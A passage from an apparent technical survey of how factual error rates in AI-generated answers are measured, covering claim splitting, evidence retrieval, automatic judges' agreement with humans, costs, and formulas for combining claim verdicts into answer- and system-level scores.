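AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models built for checking text against evidence. FActScore's splitting helped AlignScore slightly, but AlignScore was barely better than guessing without it. The same splitting lowered MiniCheck's score by nine points on short claims and GPT-4o mini's by seven points on longer answers. VeriScore's larger claims improved results on the longer answers but worsened them on the short claims.

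Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, where the original has complexity $k_o$ and its claims have a lower complexity $k_d$. Let $e_r$ be the chance that a single search for evidence misleads the judge, and $E$ the combined chance of trouble from faulty splitting and several searches. Splitting helps if

$$A(k_d)(1-E) > A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

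Suppose $e_r$ is 5% and $E$ is 15%. If a weak judge gets 60% of whole texts and 80% of small claims right, switching to small claims raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong judge gets 90% and 95% right, the switch lowers its overall accuracy from about 86% to 81%, because simpler claims help it little. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error terms separately, so the formula explains the pattern but can't predict the best claim size for a new judge.

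Researchers tested the trade-off by varying text length and the number of claims together. They built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and told GPT-4o to split each into a fixed number of claims. They scored the verdicts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims, though forcing nine claims out of one sentence is artificial. For five-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then dropped to 0.79 with nine, still above the score without splitting.

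Faulty claims caused much of the accuracy loss from splitting answers. In an answer about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter aircraft, FActScore's method produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't mention the aircraft or what the factor affects. VeriScore's method dropped that sentence. When GPT-4o reviewed and repaired FActScore's claims, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy without splitting.

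Other tests also give little reason to split as finely as possible. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into two to four smaller facts left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged, at two to four times the cost. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), judges did not perform best on the smallest claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verdicts only when each small claim came with its own evidence, and could make them worse when every claim came with the same evidence.

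All these experiments concern the verdict on a whole text. An evaluator who needs only that verdict can often skip splitting the text into claims, but measuring a claim-level error rate still requires deciding how small to make them.

### Small claims and missing context

A very small claim can match evidence about the wrong person. Suppose a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson includes the false claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Another Ann Jansson did win one, so a judge who sees only the name may accept the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her birth date and club as well could lead the judge to reject a correct claim, because an article about the right woman might not mention them.

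Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose two criteria for how much context a claim should include. Decontextuality means the claim has only one reading when it stands alone. Minimality means the extractor picks the version that the most documents could support from those that meet the first criterion. A "molecular fact" satisfies both. To write one, GPT-4 first considers whether several people share the name and what kind of detail would distinguish them, such as a profession. It then adds that detail from the answer.

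One test measured how often added context causes a correct claim to lose its support. It used generated articles that supported every fact in an answer except one, and looked for claims that lost their support only because a rewrite had added the missing fact. For example, a rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" might add that the album was a compilation. If the article doesn't mention this, the judge will reject the claim even though the release date is correct. After manual review, unnecessary context affected 1.7% of the claims in the test with SAFE's rewriting instructions and 9.6% with a simpler prompt. An answer with dozens of claims could therefore easily have one or more correct claims marked as wrong.

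They then tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and was based on an article about the right person.

| Claim version | Average length in words | Correct on all claims | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
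| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims but not overall, and the judge still missed most of those claims. The researchers reviewed 25 claims by hand and found 52% of the molecular versions minimal, compared with 16% from the simple prompt. Their method is a reasonable compromise for ambiguous names, which are probably more common in this dataset than in ordinary answers.

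Another option is to keep the claim small and show the judge the context separately. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the judge both the small claim and a longer version, with instructions to check only the small one. This can protect a correct claim from a bad rewrite. In one example, the small claim said that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, and the longer version gave someone else's real name as his. The judge rejected the longer version by itself but accepted the small claim when it saw both.

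They tested the method on the same 6,000 biographies, with the Russell-style prompt doing the splitting:

| What the judge checked | Average score | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Small claim alone | 33.0% | 43.5 |
| Claim rewritten with context | 46.0% | 43.5 |
| Small claim, with the original sentence as context | 41.5% | 43.5 |
| Small claim, with the rewritten claim as context | 46.4% | 43.5 |
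| Claim from a rewritten sentence, with that sentence as context | 61.5% | 45.5 |

The error rate for identical biographies ranges from 67% down to about 38%, while the number of claims hardly changes. A claim's context can matter more than its size. Many of the small claims began with "he" or "she", and the judge often failed to connect them to the right person. In a related comparison of each small claim with its rewritten version, about 19% of the verdicts changed. Most changed from unsupported to supported, and nearly half of those involved replacing a pronoun.

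A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, however, and Wanner and colleagues didn't compare these verdicts with human ones. When they added context to small claims from their own extractor, 16.5% of the verdicts changed to supported and only 0.5% to unsupported. The judge, a small model from 2023, may sometimes have treated the context as evidence, even though it came from the biography being checked.

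### Repeated and trivial claims

Repeated or obvious statements can also pad an answer and lower its claim-level error rate. For example, "Adil Rami is a professional football player" and "Adil Rami is a player in a football league" can count as two correct claims.

In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small Mistral model and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated statements. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without their filter, also called Core.

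| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 looks far more accurate than an ordinary Mistral model, even though its output contains almost no information. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, which scored 35.4%, probably because a model has to produce a true claim before repeating it can raise the score.

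Core works between extraction and checking. A language model trained to recognise when one statement implies another compares the claims in pairs. If one implies the other, Core can keep only one of them. It also limits how many of the chosen claims may fail to follow from the answer. Each claim gets a weight $w_i$ according to how surprising it would be to someone who knew only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person and exists:

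$$w_i = -\log P(\text{claim } i \mid \text{trivial facts})$$

A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3. Core then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{where } x_i \in \{0,1\} \text{ and } x_i + x_j \leq 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ or } j \text{ implies the other}$$

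Here $x_i$ is 1 if Core keeps claim $i$ and 0 otherwise. The version in these tests also drops any claim that follows from the trivial facts alone.

The weights matter when one claim follows from another, as "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969". With equal weights, Core might keep either claim, but the informativeness weights favor the longer one. The rule also stops a system from earning credit by listing every possibility. Saying that a coin lands both heads and tails could otherwise yield one correct claim out of two, but Core keeps the combined claim, which is false.

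Core favors fuller claims, which also changes the size of the claims the judge checks, so scores with and without it aren't comparable. With SAFE as the checker, Core lowered the score on ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. When Wanner and colleagues applied it to claim lists from ordinary biographies, it removed 38% to 52% of the claims but lowered the FActScore averages by less than four percentage points. Many claims from these biographies evidently overlap, but correct and incorrect claims do so to a similar degree.

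At the answer level, an answer that contains an error still counts as wrong, however much padding is added. A system that writes only trivial statements would still have a very low error rate at both levels, so neither rate can replace a check on whether the answers are useful.

### Proposals from 2026

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) checks each fact together with its details but scores them separately. It stores the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as time and place as qualifiers. For the Curie sentence, the core fact could be that she discovered radium, and the qualifiers could be "with Pierre" and "in 1899". The judge sees all three together and marks any that are wrong. Each counts as one unit, so the wrong year makes one unit out of three wrong, whereas a method that keeps the full statement as one claim would mark all of it as wrong.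 *TriQua* also counts repeated units only once.

On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from scores based on human verdicts by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which splits text into simple triples. TriQua had the smallest difference with all five language models the researchers tried, but its advantage over VeriScore was always less than one percentage point. The comparison also favors methods that count small units, because the human verdicts were on FActScore's small facts.

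*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. It links the entities in each sentence that take part in the same fact to form a small network. If the network is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the judge checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks each linked pair while still seeing the full sentence. If the evidence neither supports nor refutes some of the pairs, the method writes new claims for those parts only and searches again.

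To test this, the researchers matched the human-approved claims from the FaStfact study to 5,020 sentences in the original answers. ElementCheck had the best average score of the methods they compared across five groups of language models, at a reasonable cost. But it gives its final verdicts on sentences, so an error rate based on them would be a sentence-level rate, and the Curie sentence would count as one error out of one.

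A third approach trains the extractor to suit the judge. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 13,700 examples from a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for claims that led MiniCheck to the correct verdict, claims that another model rated as well formed, and output in the right format.

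The trained extractor averaged an F1 of 71.8 out of 100 across six tests. The untrained model scored 69.8 with VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 with FActScore's. The trained extractor produced 8.1 claims per text, compared with 8.3 for VeriScore's prompt and 22.9 for FActScore's. Its two-point gain over VeriScore's prompt therefore seems to come from better claims rather than a different number of them. An earlier trained method, based on *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, produced only 1.7 claims per text and scored 65.9, although it used a different judge. Since the new extractor learned from MiniCheck's verdicts, it may need retraining for another judge.

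### Comparing systems fairly

None of these methods has become standard, and error rates from different methods can't be compared. Anyone comparing systems should therefore use one extractor for all of them, with the same language model, instructions and worked examples, and remove claims that don't follow from the answers. If two systems score nearly the same, the comparison is worth repeating with a second extractor, since the two Vicuna models swapped ranks after a small change to the prompt.

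The evaluator should also publish the average number of claims per answer. Multiplying it by the pooled claim-level rate gives the average number of wrong claims per answer, which is often less sensitive to claim size. For the Curie sentence, this number is one whether the extractor produces one claim, three or six. It can still depend on claim size, since the invented Olympic medal could count as one error or four. But a reader who sees that one evaluation found 20 claims per biography and another found 43 will know not to compare their error rates directly. The number of claims also affects the answer-level rate if the judge makes mistakes, because each additional claim is another one the judge could wrongly mark as false.

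## Checking each claim against evidence

Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims from AI answers against Google results. The error rate is 2.8%, 4.9% or 45%, depending on how one counts the claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the search results. The rate also depends on which evidence the judge consults and how often the judge is wrong.

### Choosing the evidence

Suppose a judge has to check the claim "Marie Curie discovered radium in 1899". If a user asked for a summary of an article about her Nobel Prizes, the evidence is that article, and the judge can check only whether the claim is faithful to it. A supplied document is useful because the judge sees the same text as the system did, and another evaluator can repeat the check exactly.

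Wikipedia would settle the Curie claim, because it covers well-known people in detail. It is less useful when a page doesn't mention something. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 PerplexityAI statements that annotators had labelled as not supported. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. In another 7, the annotators read the whole page and found no mention of something it would probably have included if true, such as the actor Kang Ji-hwan's donations to charity. Another 3 labels were mistakes, typically because the fact was on a different page. For example, the page about the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but his own page doesn't mention it.

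The open web covers recent events and obscure people better than Wikipedia does. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of Lanny Flaherty that correctly says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't support this claim, but the film's page does, and a web search can find it. A web search can also return unreliable pages or miss material behind a paywall, and its results can change from month to month, which makes verdicts harder to reproduce.

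For specialised claims, a judge may need to know what researchers in a field generally accept. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research reports, which AI agents write after searching and combining many sources. Checking a claim in such a report can mean reading several full papers and deciding which to trust. An expert can do this, but one claim can take hours and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

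### Verdicts and what counts as an error

Song and colleagues' annotators used three labels. A claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none. It is contradicted if the evidence conflicts with at least one part. It is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or if the search results disagree with each other. Many other evaluations call inconclusive claims "not verifiable" or "not enough evidence".

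Of the 320 claims, 176 were supported, 9 were contradicted and 135 were inconclusive. There are three ways to turn these numbers into an error rate:

| Treatment of inconclusive claims | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | (9 + 135) / 320 | 45.0% |
| Counted as right | 9 / 320 | 2.8% |
| Left out | 9 / (176 + 9) | 4.9% |

If the other verdicts are correct, the true error rate is between 2.8% and 45%. Leaving out the inconclusive claims means assuming that they are wrong as often as the rest. This probably understates the error rate, because few web pages contradict an invented detail. If a chatbot makes up a minor award for a scientist, no page is likely to state that she didn't win it. But counting every inconclusive claim as wrong overstates the error rate, because the annotators found conflicting evidence for only 7 of the 135 and too little evidence for the other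 128.

The choice matters even more at the answer level, where a single inconclusive claim can make the whole answer wrong.

The main systems treat these claims differently:

| System | Possible verdicts | Treatment of unresolved claims |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Errors |
| VeriScore | Supported, unsupported | Errors |
| FaStfact | Supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, unverifiable | Errors, except "unverifiable" claims, which it leaves out |
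| OpenAI's GPT-5 grader | True, false, unsure | Not specified |

VeriScore's automatic judge has only two labels because the models that Song and colleagues tried did worse with three. FaStfact's "unverifiable" label is for opinions and ambiguous claims that the extractor should have removed. The "irrelevant" label means that a claim does not bear on the question, whether or not it is true.

OpenAI doesn't say whether "unsure" claims count as errors in its published rates. If they don't, its rates will be lower than those a VeriScore-style count would give for the same answers.

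Checkers also need a rule for claims that are partly right. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI research agents, has a judge label each statement as right, wrong or unknown. The judge labels a statement wrong if it mixes accurate and inaccurate content, and unknown if some details are correct and others can't be checked. Huang and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole sentences, so one inconclusive detail makes the sentence inconclusive.

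### How the main systems search and judge

FActScore has the simplest procedure. For each claim, a retrieval program finds a few relevant passages in Wikipedia. A language model then receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?" The verdict is whichever of the two words the model assigns the higher probability.

When ChatGPT checked the claims in its own biographies without the passages, it labeled 90.1% as supported. With the passages, it labeled 65.1% as supported, closer to the 58.3% that human annotators had found. Min and colleagues also combined a small Llama model with a test of how well a claim's words fit text from Wikipedia, and counted a claim as supported only if it passed both. This method estimated 58.7% for ChatGPT, close to the human figure, but 61.6% for PerplexityAI, where annotators had found 71.5%.

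ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than the Llama combination. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, whereas the Llama combination also rejected supported ones, and its two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out. This cancelling can help an evaluator who needs only an average. It helps less with an answer-level rate, because wrongly rejecting a single claim can make an error-free answer count as wrong.

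SAFE uses Google instead of Wikipedia. A language model writes search queries for each claim one at a time, five by default, and then decides whether the results support the claim. VeriScore searches once, using the claim itself as the query. Its judge receives up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. Repeated searches should help when the first query is poor, but Zhao and colleagues found that many of SAFE's results were duplicates. Their method, BAFE, first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if that page doesn't support the claim.

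MiniCheck is a small model that takes a document and a claim and predicts whether the document supports the claim. It doesn't search for evidence, so it suits summaries and other tasks where the evidence is already available. The 770-million-parameter version described in *MiniCheck* matched GPT-4's accuracy in 2024 at a four-hundredth of the cost. Its developers used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic mistakes, so that the model would learn to check each fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences.

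Small models still have trouble with claims that need more reasoning. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a later MiniCheck model, which has 7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's o1. On a broad collection of documents and claims, MiniCheck's F1 score was 82.0 out of 100 and o1's was 85.4. On CoverBench, a set of complex claims that includes questions about financial tables, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Adding 25,200 training examples that required combining facts from several documents raised another small model's CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

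*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) extracts and checks claims in one pass, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on claim lists and verdicts from VeriScore. The system uses each sentence of an answer as a Google query and pools the results, about 186 snippets for a typical answer. The model then takes the answer and all the snippets together as input and outputs a list of claims with a verdict for each.

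VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for systems. But it gave the same verdict on only 66% of VeriScore's claims, a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. It is therefore reasonable to use for ranking systems but risky for deciding whether a particular answer contains an error. It was also trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so it will have picked up some of VeriScore's mistakes.

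FaStfact's provisional verdict on each claim can be "supported", "not supported", "irrelevant" or a less certain label such as "likely supported". FaStfact accepts the verdict without a search only if it is one of the three definite labels and the model gave that label a high enough probability. For the remaining claims, it searches the web, downloads the full pages and picks out the passages most relevant to the claim. According to Wan and colleagues, the average page has about 7,054 words and the average search snippet about 24. Accepting some verdicts without a search saves a lot of work, but a common misconception could pass unchecked if the model labels it "supported" with high probability.

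OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 gives the judge more freedom. In tests on public sets of long-answer questions, o3 first lists the claims in an answer. OpenAI then sends each batch of ten claims to another instance of o3, along with the original question and the full answer. This instance browses the web, using up to three searches per claim, and labels each claim true, false or unsure. It must give links and excerpts for its verdicts, and can use one source for several claims.

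Having the full answer helps o3 resolve ambiguous names and pronouns. It also protects against extraction mistakes, because OpenAI instructs o3 not to count an error if the evidence contradicts only the rewritten claim and not the original answer. When the tested model has no web access, the grader ignores statements such as "no reliable information is available online", since that model couldn't have looked. One weakness is that OpenAI used o3 to grade o3's own answers as well as GPT-5's, and a model may overlook mistakes it tends to make itself.

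### How often judges agree with people

SAFE's developers reported in 2024 that it agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims. When they reviewed a sample of the disagreements, they found SAFE right in 76% of the sampled cases. If that rate held for all the disagreements, and if SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been right on about 93% of the claims. The second assumption is doubtful because people and models can make the same mistake.

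As Song and colleagues note, that test used only FActScore's biographies. The original annotators had to rely on Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web, so some of the disagreements probably came from the evidence and not from anyone's judgment. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access checked each claim, and the majority verdict became the reference:

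| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

BAFE is Zhao and colleagues' own method. It relies on Wikipedia, which is especially useful for biographies, so its advantage might be smaller on other subjects. FActScore's figure is low mostly because it checks each claim against a single Wikipedia page.

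OpenAI reports 75% agreement between people and a separate grader, which it uses on questions typical of real ChatGPT conversations. Its staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. OpenAI doesn't say how many disagreements they reviewed or how often the grader was right. A 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the claim-level error rates this grader produced, 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for the GPT-5 reasoning model. OpenAI gives no agreement figure for the grader that checks claims in batches of ten.

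FaStfact's exact label matched the human label for 85.3% of claims, and its broad type (supported, not supported or irrelevant) matched for 92.9%. Agreement on the exact label was lowest for biographies, at 68.7%, and above 94% for specialist questions and for essays and advice. Evidence about an obscure person can be hard to find, even though biographies may be easy to split into claims.

### Why agreement can be misleading

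A judge can agree with people often and still miss errors. If 80% of claims are supported, a judge that accepts every claim agrees with people 80% of the time but finds no errors.

Wang and colleagues came close to this in tests of ElementCheck, which judges whole sentences where it can. About 80% of their test sentences were supported. They gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of evidence and measured how it did on supported and unsupported sentences separately:

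| Evidence | Overall accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 search results | 79.3% | 94.5% | 16.1% |
| 20 search results | 80.3% | 97.0% | 10.9% |
| Passages from five full pages | 77.0% | 93.3% | 8.9% |
| 10 results, then a new search on unresolved parts | 81.7% | 88.9% | 52.0% |

The first and last rows differ by only about two points in overall accuracy, but the judge in the last row catches three times as many errors. More search results and full pages didn't help, perhaps because they added irrelevant text. A new search aimed at the unresolved part of a sentence helped, but it also doubled false alarms, from 5.5% of supported sentences to 11.1%.

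FaStfact scored well below 92.9% when Wang and colleagues compared three methods on 2,468 sentences from the same collection of answers, again with GPT-4o mini. They used balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported sentences equal weight. VeriScore scored 74.4%, ElementCheck 73.8% and FaStfact 65.1%. The researchers had to match FaStfact's claims to sentences, which may have lowered its score, but much of the drop from 92.9% probably comes from the change of measure.

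A newer model can catch more errors but also reject more supported sentences. With ElementCheck's full method, GPT-4o mini caught 56% of unsupported sentences and rejected 13% of those that human annotators had marked as supported. GPT-5.1 caught 80% but rejected 33%. Some of those rejections may be correct, since GPT-5.1 could detect errors that the annotators missed. But an evaluator who switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.1 would see the measured error rate rise sharply even if the answers stayed the same.

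An evaluation should therefore report what share of wrong claims its judge catches and what share of correct claims the judge rejects. Evaluators can use these figures to correct the measured error rate statistically.

### When the human labels are wrong

Seo and colleagues tested how reliable the human labels are. They took 1,749 examples from 14 collections of documents and claims, and had four large language models judge each one. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three AI judges assessed its reasoning for completeness, logic and soundness. Only 344 examples passed all three judges, and two researchers examined each of these.

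Of the 344 examples, 117 had a wrong human label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in only 68. In the full set, at least 6.7% of the labels were therefore wrong and 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous. Most corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported, so the original labels had overstated the number of errors. These percentages may not apply to the original collections, because the researchers had filtered and rebalanced the examples beforehand.

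The ambiguous examples show why careful people disagree. One article used the names "United" and "Red Devils", and a judge has to know that both can mean Manchester United. In other cases, a document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000, which may or may not be close enough. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of judges. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine, and o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck's drop probably overstates its weakness, because the researchers reviewed examples where a large model had disagreed with the label but not those where only MiniCheck had. They left the four reviewing models out of the ranking, but similar models such as o1 could still have benefited.

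Including nine worked examples in the instructions raised the scores of 11 of the 12 general models, and o1 scored highest, with an F1 of 88.7. Studies that test large models without examples therefore tend to make specialised judges look better than they are.

Experts in the subject aren't a reliable reference either, at least when they work alone. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports on questions in their own fields. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid some claims whose correct verdict they already knew among the rest. Four in five of these hidden claims contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect.

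The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Rejecting every claim would have scored 80%, because 80% of the claims were planted errors. The specialists must have missed between about a quarter and a half of those errors.

The specialists did much better when they reviewed someone else's work. In each further round, an AI agent challenged existing verdicts with evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again, but the result fits the other studies. People are better at deciding between two arguments than at finding every error themselves.

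Huang and colleagues also built an automatic judge for research reports. It processes the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, queries each one in detail, and searches again if it needs more evidence. On their test set, its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's. AI agents helped revise the labels in this set, which may have favored a judge of the same type, but the gap is large enough to suggest that SAFE's method doesn't transfer well from biographies to research.

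### Where searches go wrong

Search works best when a web page states the claim in similar words. Song and colleagues' system supported the claim that Indigenous women in Australia got the vote much later than other women, because a search result gave the dates. It could not support the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, because no search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. The researchers also searched extensively and found nothing for or against the claim.

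Some claims can't be turned into a good query. One claim mentioned a 2019 review in the journal *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* about how nicotine affects men and women differently, but didn't identify the review. Other claims depend on too many sources, such as the claim that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world. A judge would have to draw a conclusion from a large body of economic evidence, which ten snippets can't provide.

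Most search results neither support nor contradict a claim, even when the claim is well formed. In the 320-claim study, the top result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth result 13.3% of the time. Snippets often cut off mid-sentence, so the judge may return "inconclusive" even when the linked page contains the answer.

An ambiguous name can lead a search to the wrong person, as with the two athletes called Ann Jansson. Outdated and copied pages are harder to detect. A 2019 page that names a company's chief executive at the time may lead the judge to reject a correct claim about the current one. If several websites copy a wrong date from each other, the judge may treat them as independent confirmation.

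Systems that search the web can also copy an error from the page that the judge later consults. Wikipedia's article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala stated that the film *Kick* had won him "various" awards for a debut director, although a table in the same article listed only one. PerplexityAI repeated the mistake. Min and colleagues' annotators caught it, but an automatic judge that found only the sentence about various awards would have accepted the claim.

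### Checking an answer's own citations

When an answer cites sources, a judge can check each claim against the cited page. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) did this for 14 models that answered 130 research questions with web search. An AI judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in each cited statement with the source. A statement failed if the source contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain.

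Checking whether the cited page supports the claim can catch errors that a check of the link and topic would miss. For example, an answer might say that Curie discovered radium in 1899 and cite a real page about radium that gives the year as 1898.

The presence of a citation may be very weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In Min and colleagues' 2023 study, 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

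Citation checks also tend to leave out much of the answer, because existing tools usually skip sentences that have no citation of their own (*DEER*, 2025). Writers often cite a source once and then discuss it for several sentences, so *DEER* uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences a claim depends on, and checks the claim against the sources those sentences cite. If none of those sources supports the claim, *DEER* counts it as unsupported.

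A claim can pass all these checks and still be false. Huang and colleagues note that the cited source may be outdated or disputed, or that the system may have picked the one paper that supports its claim. A citation check therefore tests only faithfulness to the cited page, and its error rate shouldn't be treated as a factual error rate.

### What checking costs

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography in 2023, so checking their later set of 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost about $26,000. Automatic checking wasn't always much cheaper at first. In 2024, Song and colleagues paid $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, to evaluate 400 GPT-4o answers with large commercial models. To avoid paying for each request, they then trained smaller open models to do the same work.

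Slowness can be as much of an obstacle as price. VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches for a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, which takes around 100 seconds. VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast. SAFE took 28.7 minutes per answer in Zhao and colleagues' test, but no steps were run in parallel, so an evaluator with enough computing capacity could shorten this considerably.

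Published reductions in token use depend heavily on the setup. Wan and colleagues measured about 5,600 tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per answer for FaStfact, 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. Wang and colleagues measured about 22,800, 30,800 and 58,900 on largely the same answers. The order is the same, but FaStfact used 75% fewer tokens than VeriScore in the first set of measurements and only 26% fewer in the second.

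Small models that explain their verdicts save less than MiniCheck did. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes small models that reason through a claim sentence by sentence and cost a third to a sixth as much as the best closed models it tested. With long documents and long claims, they took 34 to 38 seconds per example, compared with about 50 for the large models.

BAFE and FaStfact both save money by searching the web only for claims that a cheaper check didn't settle. How they choose those claims affects which mistakes remain. BAFE searches the web only when Wikipedia doesn't support a claim, so this second step can correct true claims wrongly marked as unsupported, but it never rechecks false claims that the first step accepted. An evaluator can measure how often the first step accepts false claims by running a random sample of accepted claims through the full search.

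## Combining verdicts into scores for answers and systems

Once every claim has a verdict, an evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score for the system. The four example answers from the first section contain 5, 10, 10 and 25 claims, of which 0, 0, 1 and 4 are wrong. Their error rate can be 3.6%, 6.5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on the formula.

### Six formulas for the same verdicts

As before, there are $N$ answers, and answer $i$ has $n_i$ claims, of which $w_i$ are wrong. Let $m_i$ be the number of major errors in answer $i$, and $v_i$ the sum of the severity weights of its wrong claims. Suppose one of the five wrong claims is a major error with weight 1, and the other four are minor errors with weight 0.2 each. The major error is in answer D, the longest.

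The last two columns show what happens if all five errors are in D, or all five are in A, the shortest answer.

| Score | Formula | Original example | All errors in D | All errors in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled claim-level rate | $\sum_i w_i / \sum_i n_i$ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Per-answer average | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i / n_i$ | 6.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Answers with any error | share with $w_i \geq 1$ | 50% | 25% | 25% |
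| Answers with a major error | share with $m_i \geq 1$ | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Errors per answer | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i$ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Severity-weighted rate | $\sum_i v_i / \sum_i n_i$ | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The pooled rate is the chance that a claim drawn at random from all the answers is wrong. The per-answer average is the chance that a claim is wrong if we first draw an answer at random and then draw a claim from it. Errors per answer is the average number of corrections an answer needs. The severity-weighted rate gives a wrong drug dose more weight than a wrong middle name, but someone has to choose the weights. If minor errors had a weight of 0.5, the rate would be 6% instead of 3.6%.

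The pooled rate and the per-answer average are easy to confuse because both are shares of claims. In the pooled rate, each wrong claim adds 2 percentage points wherever it is. In the per-answer average, a wrong claim adds 5 points if it is in A and only 1 point if it is in D. If $e_i = w_i/n_i$ is the error share of answer $i$ and $\bar{n}$ is the average number of claims, the two are related by

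$$\text{pooled rate} = \text{per-answer average} + \frac{\text{Cov}(n_i, e_i)}{\bar{n}}$$

The covariance is positive when longer answers have higher error shares, as in the original example, where the last term is 3.5 points. It can also be negative. In the first section's comparison of two legal question-answering systems, pooling slightly raised one system's error rate and lowered the other's.

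Min and colleagues define FActScore as a per-answer average, but *OpenFActScore* describes it as the number of supported facts divided by the number generated, which reads like a rate pooled across answers. Recalculating a published score from that description could give a slightly different number.

### Why precision rewards short answers

A system can lower all six scores by including only its highest-confidence claims. For example, a biography that gives only a famous person's profession will rarely contain an error.

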